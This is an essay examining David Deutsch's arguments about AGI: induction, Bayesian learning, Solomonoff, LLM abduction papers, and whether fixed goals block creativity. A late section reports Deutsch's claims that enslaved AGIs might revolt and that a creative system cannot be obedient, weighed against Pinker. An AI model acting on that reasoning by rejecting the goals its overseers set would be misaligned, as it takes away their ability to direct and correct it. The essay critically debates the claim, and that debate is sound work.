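Pinker thinks the idea of AGI is confused. In his conversation with Deutsch, he described intelligence as "a gadget", a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail in others. He thinks people take the idea of general intelligence from IQ tests, imagine a pure substance that Einstein had more of than other people, and then expect engineers to put even more of it into a computer. He sees no reason to hope that ChatGPT will learn to drive, because driving needs different knowledge and works on a different timescale. He also thinks nobody wants one machine that can both fly across the Atlantic and perform brain surgery.

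Deutsch replied with the example of his washing machine. Half a century ago, manufacturers built special circuits that could only control a washing machine. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that it was easier to program one for the job. Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Deutsch conceded that "input-output is a thing that doesn't universalise", so screens, motors and sensors will always need specialised hardware. But he thought it might still be convenient to make the underlying computation general.

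The washing machine shows that general hardware can be cheaper than special hardware, but its program is still narrow, so it is not an example of general intelligence. Pinker's argument also does not show that AGI is incoherent. He accepts that a universal machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. He doubts that building one would be efficient or desirable, and would rather have tools that carry out the tasks people set them. Human beings are also a difficult case for his argument. Even if their minds are collections of special mechanisms, those mechanisms together produced aircraft and brain surgery, although humans did not evolve for either.

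### Differences between people, and a cat at a door

Patel questioned the all-or-nothing claim by pointing to differences in ability between people. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether such people could create a theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, except where brain damage prevents it. If a problem affects 24 per cent of a population, he said, the cause must be their ideas rather than their brains. He compared these people to Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. To understand quantum computers, someone from a very different culture might have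 to learn a whole way of thinking as well as a language.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted at birth by different families have a correlation of about 0.8, close to that between one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that such twins might share some unknown trait that parents respond to without realising it, and that the way parents treat the child might then affect its IQ. Patel objected that researchers had never identified this trait, although parents supposedly reacted to it reliably.

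Deutsch's suggestion is possible, but appealing to an unknown trait could explain away almost any result about heredity, and he normally rejects explanations of that sort. He also did not need it, because his theory allows people to differ in speed and memory, and he accepts that genes can influence a person's initial ideas. High heritability would be a problem for his view that people could largely overcome these differences if they wanted to, but it would not show that anyone is incapable of understanding quantum theory given unlimited time and help. No ordinary test can show that either, so the claim that all people are universal is very hard to check.

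Patel's other example was a cat that wants to open a door. It climbs onto a counter and jumps on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. Patel thought this looked like a conjecture followed by an experiment, and so like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch disagreed. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen, using a very sophisticated genetic program that turns new sights into suitable behaviour. Cats, he said, may have inherited something similar from ancestors that had to get through undergrowth. He argued that the wolf's behaviour is not creative because "that same program will lead the next wolf to do the same thing".

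Deutsch himself holds, however, that a human mind is also a program, so an exact copy of it in exactly the same circumstances would also do the same thing, apart from any random steps. Repeatability therefore cannot distinguish people from wolves. A better test is his question of whether the animal created the knowledge or already had it in its genes, but nobody can answer that just by watching a cat open a door. Deutsch also pointed out that no animal tells stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining. This shows a large difference between humans and cats, but it doesn't rule out something in between.

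### Apes, genes and brain size

Deutsch argues from DNA that AGI may need only one new idea. This argument also assumes a sharp break, this time between humans and apes. The genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees include about 35 million single letters of DNA, which is a small number only compared with the roughly three billion in the genome, though most of these differences probably have no effect on the brain.

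A short genetic change need not contain an idea, since it might only make the brain produce new cells for longer. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in the brains of many species, concluded in 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size, and is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If so, human intelligence may have grown gradually as brains grew, and then much faster once people could pass on what they had learned.

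Deutsch does not think size is what matters. He told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, though he called the project highly immoral. An ape has far less memory, but he pointed out that people use only a little of theirs at any one time. If he is right, the difference between apes and humans is mainly in software. But nobody has tried the rewiring, so his guess is not evidence against the importance of size.

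Neuron counts also do not settle whether the change was gradual or sudden, because they do not measure how the neurons connect, and a steady increase in neurons could still have led to a sudden new ability. The gap between living apes and living humans is a poor guide too, because every species between them is extinct, so they would look like two separate kinds even if the change had been gradual.

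If brain size did make most of the difference, the small genetic gap would suggest, contrary to Deutsch, that developers might get further by enlarging an AI system than by waiting for a new idea. The system would already need to have the equivalent of what a chimpanzee's brain has.

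## Can new explanations be learned from data?

Developers make AI systems larger mainly so that the systems can learn more from data. Deutsch thinks that neither people nor machines get explanations from data, however much they have. He takes this view from Karl Popper, who thought that observations serve only to show which guesses are wrong.

### Popper's case against induction

Induction is inference from observed cases to a general rule or to cases nobody has observed. For example, we infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day on record. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't justify it either. Appealing to the past success of such inferences is circular, because expecting them to keep working is another induction. Popper recast this circularity as an infinite regress, in which any principle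 that justified induction would need a further principle to justify it.

Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but kept induction, as Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. Reichenbach argued that if any method can find out about the future, induction can, so people may as well use it. Popper concluded that science must do without induction.

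In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He thought Adler's theory fitted every case only because it ruled nothing out. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the Sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's expedition that year had found no shift, it would have refuted the theory. For Popper, observations matter in science because they can refute a theory that somebody has already proposed.

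A geometry puzzle shows why observations can't themselves supply the theory. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the disc into pieces. One point leaves 1 piece, two points give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. The first five numbers fit both doubling and the correct rule, so we can't tell from them which is right. To find out, we have to explain how the lines divide the disc. Each line adds one piece, plus another for every earlier line it crosses. Six points give 15 lines and at most 15 crossings, which with the original disc makes 31 pieces.

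Norton thinks Popper went too far in rejecting induction. When the US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution against sceptics, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended climate science, both argued at length from accumulated evidence to the theory. Rejecting induction also makes it hard to explain why an engineer designing a bridge should rely on well-tested mechanics rather than an untested rival. Popper can say that the tested theory has survived so far, but without induction that is no reason to expect it to hold next year. Deutsch replies in Walker's *Against Bayesianism* that people can use knowledge without having to justify it. That may describe what engineers do, but it doesn't explain why relying on tested theories works so well.

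Norton's own solution is that no universal rule of induction exists and that each inductive inference depends on facts about its subject. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a metal can infer the melting point of the rest, because pure samples of a metal are alike in that respect. A chemist who melts one candle can infer much less about wax in general. On this account, scientists can learn from data, but only with the help of what they already believe. Norton and Popper disagree about whether evidence can support a theory, but neither holds that data alone are enough to choose one.

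### The oracle

Deutsch adds that even perfect prediction would not amount to an explanation. In *The Theory of Everything*, he imagines memorising a formula that gives the position of every planet at any time. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the astronomical archives do, but someone who memorises it understands the planets' motion no better than someone who memorises the archives. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, explains the motion by the curvature of space and time, and the planets' positions are just some of the theory's consequences.

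In this chapter, the first of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch then imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives humanity an "oracle" that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the ship would explode on take-off, but not why or what to change. To improve the design, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories and test flights, but people would still have to think of the theories and of the experiments to ask about.

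Some research suggests that AI systems can predict well without finding the underlying law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes tests of whether predictive models had learned a realistic picture of the system behind their data. The models did so in the simplest cases, but their ability fell quickly as the cases became more complex. In one test, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to related problems, which is very close to Deutsch's memorised formula.

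But the oracle predicts only how experiments turn out, whereas an LLM predicts text, including the explanations people write. An engineer can ask an LLM why the spaceship exploded and get an explanation, which the oracle can't offer, though the explanation may be wrong or may repeat a textbook.

If the oracle in the thought experiment can predict the outcome of any experiment, it can also predict one in which a team of physicists spends ten years studying the exploding spaceship and writes a report. Its prediction would have to include the report and the explanation in it. Deutsch could reply that such a machine must be simulating the physicists, and that the explanation comes from them rather than from the prediction. That seems right, but it means that a good enough predictor of what people write would need something like human creativity inside it. Nobody has shown that today's models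 are anywhere near that good, but the example does show that training a system to predict doesn't by itself limit it to prediction.

### Bayes' rule and the missing hypothesis

Many researchers think of learning as adjusting probabilities by Bayes' rule. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch objected that this adjustment "cannot generate novel guesses". His example was a person watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this intelligently, the watcher must guess that the groove is for starting a fire. Adjusting probabilities can only fine-tune or choose among guesses the watcher already has.

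Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of P(H) times the probability of E if H is true.

The orbit of Mercury makes a good example. In the nineteenth century astronomers found that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Suppose an astronomer considers two explanations. An undiscovered planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, might be pulling on Mercury, or Venus might be heavier than people thought. The astronomer gives Vulcan a probability of 0.8 and a heavier Venus 0.2, then looks for Vulcan during an eclipse and sees nothing. If Vulcan exists, there is a 0.3 chance of missing it. If it doesn't, the chance of seeing nothing is 1. (These numbers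 are invented.) Then:

P(E) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.44

P(Vulcan given E) = 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.55

The correct explanation was that space and time are curved. Nobody had thought of it, so it has a probability of zero at the start. Further searches also find nothing:

| Eclipse searches | Vulcan | Heavier Venus | Curved space and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
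| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

The astronomer has followed the rule correctly and ends up 99 per cent sure of something false. The true hypothesis predicted each result with certainty, but it started with a probability of zero, so its updated probability is 1 × 0 ÷ 0.44 = 0, and no later evidence can raise it.

A careful Bayesian would reserve a small probability, say 0.01, for "something else". If later measurements ruled out a heavier Venus too, this probability would rise towards 1 and serve as a useful warning. But "something else" makes no definite predictions, so the astronomer has no principled way to calculate how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Even a high probability for "something else" would not give the astronomer the idea of curved space.

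Deutsch accepts Bayes' rule as mathematics. He told Walker that he doesn't object to people using it to judge, for instance, how surprising it is that their milkman was born in the same small village as they were. Walker brought up the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can "look before you leap", and large worlds, where you can't. A card game is a small world because the players can list every possible hand. Science is a large world, and Deutsch agreed that using Bayes' rule there is an error.

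Deutsch also denies that scientists are looking for probable theories. *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* compares the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun with its negation. If the theory has a probability of 0.9, its negation must have 0.1. But the negation explains nothing, so whatever scientists value in the theory is not a probability. He adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so their joint probability is zero, although together they contain much of what people know about physics. A Bayesian can answer that physicists believe each theory to be approximately true in certain conditions, and those two claims don't conflict. This answers the point about contradiction but not the Sun example, where Deutsch seems right that being probable and being explanatory are different virtues. *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian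 Quantum Theory* (Deutsch 2016) gives an account of scientific testing that doesn't use probabilities of theories.

Deutsch also relies on a theorem that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. In an example with a die, the hypothesis is that it shows six and the evidence is that it shows an even number. The evidence raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the hypothesis into a part that the evidence implies ("six or even") and a remainder ("six or odd"). The evidence lowers the probability of the remainder from 4/6 to 1/3. They concluded that evidence only seems to support what goes beyond it. The arithmetic is correct, but it is strange to treat "six or odd" as the part of "six" that goes beyond "even", and the evidence still makes a bet on six more likely to win. Bayes' rule cannot supply a missing hypothesis, which is a much better reason to doubt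 that it describes discovery.

### Solomonoff's complete list

One answer to the problem is to leave nothing off the list. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Each program starts with a weight that depends on its length in binary digits, or bits:

weight ≈ 2^(−length in bits)

A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To make a prediction, one discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and then, for each possible next observation, adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict it.

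The list now includes curved space and time. Suppose the shortest program for calculating orbits takes 1,000 bits using Newton's laws and 1,200 using Einstein's. Einstein's program then starts out 2^200 times less probable than Newton's, a factor with 61 digits. Each observation to which Einstein's program gives twice the probability that Newton's does would halve that factor, so the two would be equally probable after 200 such observations. Solomonoff also proved that if a computable process generates the data, the sum of the method's squared prediction errors stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

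This answers the charge that Bayesian learners must always leave out some hypotheses. The list contains only hypotheses that a computer can express, but Deutsch could hardly object to that, because he thinks a computer can simulate any finite physical process.

Nobody can carry out the method. It requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the data, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Researchers can set a time limit for each program, but there are still far too many to try. Trying every program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would take some 40 trillion years at a billion programs a second. Solomonoff's list includes Einstein's theory in the way that the set of all possible books includes *On the Origin of Species*, with nothing to show how to find it.

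The list also ranks programs by their length and their fit to the data, which is not the same as ranking explanations. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that it "simply doesn't matter" whether one ascribes astronomers' observations to gravitational fields or to curved space, as long as the predictions come out right. Deutsch quotes this remark as an example of the mistake he is attacking. Solomonoff's method fits Weinberg's view, because two programs with the same output contribute equally to a prediction unless their lengths differ. Defenders of the method can reply that a very short program for a large body of data will usually have to reflect whatever produced the data. That is plausible, but it is a further claim about the world and not part of the mathematics.

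### Networks that guess and discard

Neural networks don't search through all programs. Training makes their good guesses much less rare than they would be by chance. Suppose a trained network writes a correct solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who runs a reliable check on 30,000 attempts will find at least one correct solution about 95 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works roughly this way. An LLM proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

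Here the network generates guesses and the check removes errors, which looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. Nobody derives the solution from data. Deutsch, quoting Miller, told Walker that a theory needs no special credentials to enter science. If so, it doesn't matter whether a guess came from a dream or from a network trained on other people's writing.

Deutsch can still object to the standard of criticism. He points out that scientists reject most theories without testing them, because they are bad explanations. Nobody has tested, or should test, the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. There are infinitely many theories like it, so a system that could only run tests would never get through them. An LLM can also reject the grass cure and give a sensible reason, though its training text contains plenty of similar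 reasoning. A fixed test is also a problem because people chose it and the system can't replace it, which is the basis of Deutsch's argument about objectives.

Deutsch accepts that making guesses and discarding the bad ones can create some kind of knowledge. In his view, evolution put a great deal of knowledge into wolves' genes by varying them blindly and eliminating the failures. But he denies that evolution created explanations this way before there were people. So he needs to say what a person does that a network with a good checker cannot, and by his own account nobody yet understands creativity well enough to do so.

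### Could an LLM have found general relativity?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the missing ability is abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain an observation. Zahavy argues that LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. Someone uses deduction when they know that rain wets the street and that it is raining, and conclude that the street is wet. They use induction when they infer the rule from many rainy days with wet streets, and abduction when they see a wet street and suppose that it rained. The paper argues from history and reports no experiment, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it as a position paper.

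Zahavy's title comes from a letter in which Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to basic assumptions, or axioms, then deduces their consequences and compares these with experience. Zahavy asks whether an LLM with the knowledge of Einstein's time could have made the jump to general relativity.

He thinks induction would not have been enough to discover general relativity, because Newton's predictions were almost all accurate. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and would probably have added a planet to account for Mercury too. Deduction would not have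 been enough either, because it starts from axioms and can't supply them.

According to Zahavy, Einstein got his axioms by imagining physical sensations. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects hit the floor as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. He did not finish turning this idea into equations until November 1915, partly because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had wrongly rejected a nearly correct version in 1913. Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly do this later work if given Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that LLMs can choose the best of several known explanations,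 as a doctor does in a diagnosis.

His remedy is the world model, a system that simulates an environment and lets an AI agent act in it. An agent could cut the simulated lift's cable and see what happens. He hopes more accurate world models will let AI systems do what Einstein did in his head.

Deutsch would agree that data did not lead Einstein to general relativity, but he should not accept a simulator as the remedy. Even a perfect simulator would be an oracle, which predicts what will happen without explaining why. Somebody would still have to think of cutting a lift's cable in the simulation, and then see why the result matters. Newton's physics already predicted that everything in a falling lift would float. Einstein found a new explanation for the floating, which a simulation of it would not have contained.

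Zahavy's argument about errors has a weakness too. As he himself explains, Einstein did have a problem to work on, because gravity acts instantly at any distance in Newton's theory, which conflicts with the field theories of electromagnetism. Zahavy even thinks an AI could spot such a conflict in the scientific literature. A trained LLM doesn't need a prediction error to respond to the conflict, since a physicist can describe it and ask for ways to resolve it. The history of general relativity shows that a discovery can begin without a mismatch between theory and data, but it doesn't show whether an LLM would have proposed a good resolution.

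### Replies to Zahavy

Several replies concern whether abduction requires a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that some abduction doesn't. He describes giving a model a diagram from research on gravitational memory, the lasting change that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The model suggested that the mathematics at the diagram's centre was equivalent to a method for mapping matter from the distorted images of distant galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer proposes a system that would generate many such guesses, try hard to refute them and report nothing by default. He says that one episode doesn't show general creativity, and he hasn't yet run the benchmark he designed. Noticing that two known structures are the same is a smaller step than inventing a new one, though Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent was arguably a step of this kind.

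Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use Max Planck as their counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed, without imagining any bodily experience, that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. They say he was motivated by classical physics' prediction that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. That history is doubtful, because physicists only began to speak of this "ultraviolet catastrophe" about a decade later. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements, then spent two months looking for a reason why it should hold. His case supports Deutsch's distinction between prediction and explanation rather well, since he had the prediction before he had any explanation for it.

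Balani and Panda still think LLMs lack abduction, because a network uses no more energy to give a false answer than a true one, so nothing forces it to give up a bad theory. They haven't tested this idea, and it is not clear why the penalty for error has to be physical. A program can delete failed guesses without using extra energy for each mistake. They also mention a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route from quantum theory. But Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, and much of the theory he started from did not exist in 1915.

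*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which models were given puzzles with part of a structure missing. In the simplest puzzle, one item leads to some hidden items, which lead to one final item. The natural answer is a single hidden item. Extra rules then introduce an operation that must move at least one hidden item, put everything back when repeated, and leave the links at both ends unchanged. The rules allow at most three hidden items. The only solution has three, with the linked item staying put and the other two swapping places.

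Without the extra rules, three leading commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials. With them, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162. Two open models that answer without first writing out any reasoning broke a rule in nearly every case. So the better models can abandon an obvious answer and build a structure that the data did not contain. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the rules that made the obvious answer wrong and the form of the solution. Einstein had to come up with the equivalent of those rules himself, and the experiment did not test that step.

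Balani and Panda cite a benchmark by Sun and Saparov on which models found good hypotheses in simple artificial worlds but did much worse in complicated ones. Salimi and colleagues report a similar pattern in a survey, but it covers models of up to 72 billion weights, so it is a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

### What Popper's argument rules out

None of these objections refutes Popper's point that data alone do not determine a theory. Solomonoff's method must favor short programs before it receives any data, and Norton's chemist must already know something about metals. A neural network's design and training method also make some patterns easier to learn than others. Without such a bias, nothing would favor one continuation of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over any other.

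A system trained on data might still be able to create a theory. Human babies also begin with a learning system and a stream of experience, and some grow up to be physicists. Popper would say that they get there by guessing and correcting their guesses, with experience as one source of correction. A trained network could do the same, with its training shaping its guesses without determining them, much as an education does. To rule this out, Deutsch would have to show that what networks do is not conjecture and criticism. He can't show that from Popper's logic, which is about how theories relate to evidence, not which machines can think of them.

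It is hard to check whether a network has created an explanation. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel uses Popper's standard to challenge claims that LLMs have derived new science. Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they can't rule out that an apparently original idea was already there. For the same reason, they can't refute the claim that LLMs only recombine what people have written, since its defenders can always suppose that the idea was somewhere in the data. Better evidence would be a solution to a problem that experts had long tried and failed to solve, because the data is unlikely to have contained such a solution unnoticed.

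## Does training towards a fixed goal lead away from generality?

Deutsch calls AI the opposite of AGI because developers make a program better at reaching a goal they chose, whereas a person must be able to question and replace goals.

### The chess argument

Deutsch's main example is the chess engine, which searches through possible continuations. If every position offers 30 legal moves, an engine that looks four moves ahead for each side has 30^8, or about 656 billion, sequences to consider. Programmers learned long ago how to skip most of them. Suppose the engine has found one move that keeps the game level and then finds that a second move allows a reply that wins the engine's queen. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. In the best case this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the 656 billion sequences to about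 1.6 million.

Later engines also ignore moves that merely look unpromising. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a neural network to decide which moves to examine. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, point out that AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than older engines, though still thousands of times more than a human grandmaster.

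In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that every improvement towards a fixed goal narrows what a program can consider. A person playing chess might try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces, borrow an idea from another interest, or get bored and invent a new game. A chess engine cannot have any of these thoughts, and he calls this disability "the very means by which it plays chess".

This history leaves out two other reasons chess engines improved. Faster computers let them search more positions, and programmers found better ways to judge a position. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet it found strategies that human players had undervalued, such as pushing pawns at the edge of the board. Its fixed goal allowed new ideas about how to win at chess, but not about anything else.

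Training towards a narrow goal can also make a system perform badly in unusual situations. Budd and Scarfe describe how Adam Gleave's team trained programs in 2022 to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo. These programs played Go badly but won 97 per cent of the time by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. After KataGo's developers had trained it to resist such tricks, the same approach still won 17.5 per cent of the time. Deutsch similarly thinks that forcing somebody's creativity into a single channel makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

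### Disobedience and tests

Deutsch writes that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality". He had already argued in *Creative blocks* that people cannot specify what distinguishes human brains the way they can specify everything else about a program. In the later essay he adds that objectives are themselves ideas, which a thinker creates during a search and keeps revising. He therefore rules out building an AGI by training a program to pass tests.

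Disobedience is difficult to test. Deutsch imagines a school where it is a compulsory subject, with an exam at the end of term and presumably extra credit for not turning up. A pupil who stayed away to earn the credit would be obeying the rules. Deutsch's own experiment with ChatGPT has the same problem. He told Naval that he had ordered it to disobey him, and that it tried to obey without understanding what he wanted. But refusing would also have been a way of following the order, so it is hard to see what result could have impressed him.

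It doesn't follow that tests cannot help to produce an AGI. A university that selects physics students by examination has not specified what they will go on to discover. Deutsch needs the further claim that training people or programs to pass tests suppresses creativity, which he believes about children. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that society could never improve if schools fully succeeded in teaching obedience and existing theories, but that people make progress anyway. So this kind of training does not always destroy people's existing creativity, though that doesn't show that it could produce creativity in a machine.

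Deutsch also proposes a more exact property that every AGI must have, though he does not say that having it would be enough. Nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state, except by running it, that it will never think of a particular idea. A chess engine lacks this property, since anyone who reads its code can see that it will never produce a recipe for soup. An LLM seems to have it, at least for text, because it gives some probability, however small, to every possible next word, so nobody can prove that it will never produce a given short passage. Deutsch could reply, correctly, that producing a sentence is different from considering the idea it expresses. But then nobody can apply his criterion without first knowing what it takes to consider an idea.

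Deutsch does accept one kind of evidence for AGI. Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts an exchange on 24 September 2025 between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. According to The Decoder, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing if the model could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. This is consistent with his view of tests, because it is a way to recognise an AGI that already exists. If developers began to reward models for giving such explanations, the explanations would be much weaker evidence.

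### Definitions and Gödel's theorem

Deutsch uses Gödel's theorem to support his claim that any definition of creativity would confine it. For any suitable set of rules for arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false, so if the rules prove only truths, they cannot prove it, and it is therefore true.

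People see this by reasoning about the rules from outside. Deutsch stresses that mathematicians accepted Gödel's argument as a genuine proof, though no earlier definition of proof covered it. He thinks people can step outside their existing ideas like this at any point, not only when they reach some distant limit. Darwin, for example, gave the old words "natural" and "selection" a new meaning that let him solve a very old problem.

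A simple program can also step outside a set of rules. It can construct Gödel's statement for a set of axioms, add it as a new axiom, and repeat the process with each enlarged set. Every step goes beyond the previous system, but the routine as a whole still follows fixed rules, and there are truths it will never prove.

But on Deutsch's own view, following fixed rules cannot by itself rule out creativity, because people are programs too. In the conversation with Pinker that Walker hosted, he said "I am a computer program", but denied that he was running an algorithm. In the strict sense, an algorithm must stop once it has computed what its designer intended. By contrast, a physicist who spends a year on a problem may solve it, fail, or report that it is insoluble. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't separate people from AI systems. A web server is supposed to run indefinitely, and an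 AI agent can also report that its task is impossible.

A definition also doesn't always limit what it defines. Turing defined a universal computer exactly, but his definition doesn't limit what people will program one to do. A definition of creativity might likewise describe an ability without listing what it produces. Deutsch seems to need something like this himself, since he hopes for a theory that explains why a program with a certain property would be generally intelligent.

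In 2024 he made a more modest claim to Naval, that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That would include his own position that training towards a fixed goal will never produce an AGI. He would probably not mind, because he said such questions depend on argument, not proof.

### Could a machine have thought of uranium?

Pinker, following Hume, thinks a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. Deutsch had warned that AGIs forced to work for people might revolt. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answered that a system without such freedom would not be general, because a creative system cannot be obedient.

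Deutsch's example was a machine built in 1900 to find a way of producing as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Part of the answer turned out to be nuclear power, which depends on the properties of the uranium atom. Physicists had recently discovered radioactivity, but nobody would have expected uranium to be relevant. If the designers had limited the machine to subjects that seemed useful in 1900, it could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks any such limit eventually leads to a dead end, even for a machine that only makes small improvements.

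Pinker agreed that the machine might need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why its goals had to be unlimited too. He said that even a thermostat has a goal, in the sense that it reduces the difference between the actual temperature and the one set on its dial. Deutsch replied that a thermostat is not creative. A creative machine in 1900 would have had to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. He said it would need values to make that choice, and that it would get stuck again if it couldn't change them.

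The uranium example supports Pinker's position better than Deutsch's. The machine must be free to drop any plan and adopt unexpected intermediate goals, such as finding out what happens inside a heavy atom, but it could do this while keeping the final goal of producing electricity. Deutsch also mentioned that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and crossword-solving. The codebreakers who used these skills were very inventive in pursuing a goal their governments had set. They could have rejected the goal, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb project in 1944, but it isn't clear how the freedom to leave made those who stayed better at solving their problems.

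Deutsch could make a better argument from the consequences of learning to use uranium. Nobody in 1900 could have told the machine how to weigh cheap electricity against waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, because nobody knew that such waste would exist. New knowledge raises new questions about what is worth wanting, and the original instructions may not answer them. The machine could refer these questions to people, as Pinker would prefer. It would then depend on people for part of the work, but it might still have discovered nuclear power by itself, which would be substantial progress towards creating explanations.

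### Do creative people need constraints?

Budd, a mathematician, and Scarfe, who runs the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, partly agree with Deutsch, though their essay does not mention him. They rely on the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who argues that fixed goals hinder ambitious discoveries because the necessary steps often look nothing like progress. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site.

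Stanley's evidence includes Picbreeder, a website he launched in 2007. It showed users several variants of an image, and they chose one as the parent of the next set. They could also publish their images for others to evolve further. One line of images became a skull, although the people who chose its ancestors were not trying to make one. Somebody had liked a symmetrical shape, and later images kept the symmetry.

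A small neural network generated each picture. In 2025 Stanley and his colleagues reported that the skull's network was well organised, so that changing one number could open the mouth and changing another could make an eye wink. They then trained the same kind of network directly to reproduce the skull. It produced an almost identical picture, but its internal structure was tangled and lacked the organisation that would make further changes easy.

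The experiment is better evidence against narrow goals than against fixed ones, so it supports Deutsch less than it seems to. Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison was not quite fair, since a network that only has to reproduce one picture does not need to learn anything general. They note that image generators trained on more pictures than they can memorise do learn interesting internal structure.

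The essay's subtitle, "And Why Creativity Must Be Constrained", contradicts Deutsch less than it seems to. He wants the whole space of ideas to be open to an AGI, and he objects to limits that a thinker cannot question. But he also believes that people must reject most of their guesses, which is a severe constraint. Budd and Scarfe quote the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote that dropping all constraints invites "not creativity, but confusion". She meant the constraints of a subject, such as the rules of harmony, which a composer who understands them can change.

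Budd and Scarfe disagree with Deutsch mainly about motives. Deutsch told Altman that human thinking consists mostly of choosing motives, while Budd and Scarfe argue that creativity does not require intent. They say it may not matter whether an AI theorem prover cares about the theorem. They also call a famous AlphaGo move from its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol an authentic creative discovery, though AlphaGo's only goal was to win. They agree with Deutsch that fixed goals can hinder discovery, but not that a creative system must choose its own goals.

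### What training rewards and what a system learns

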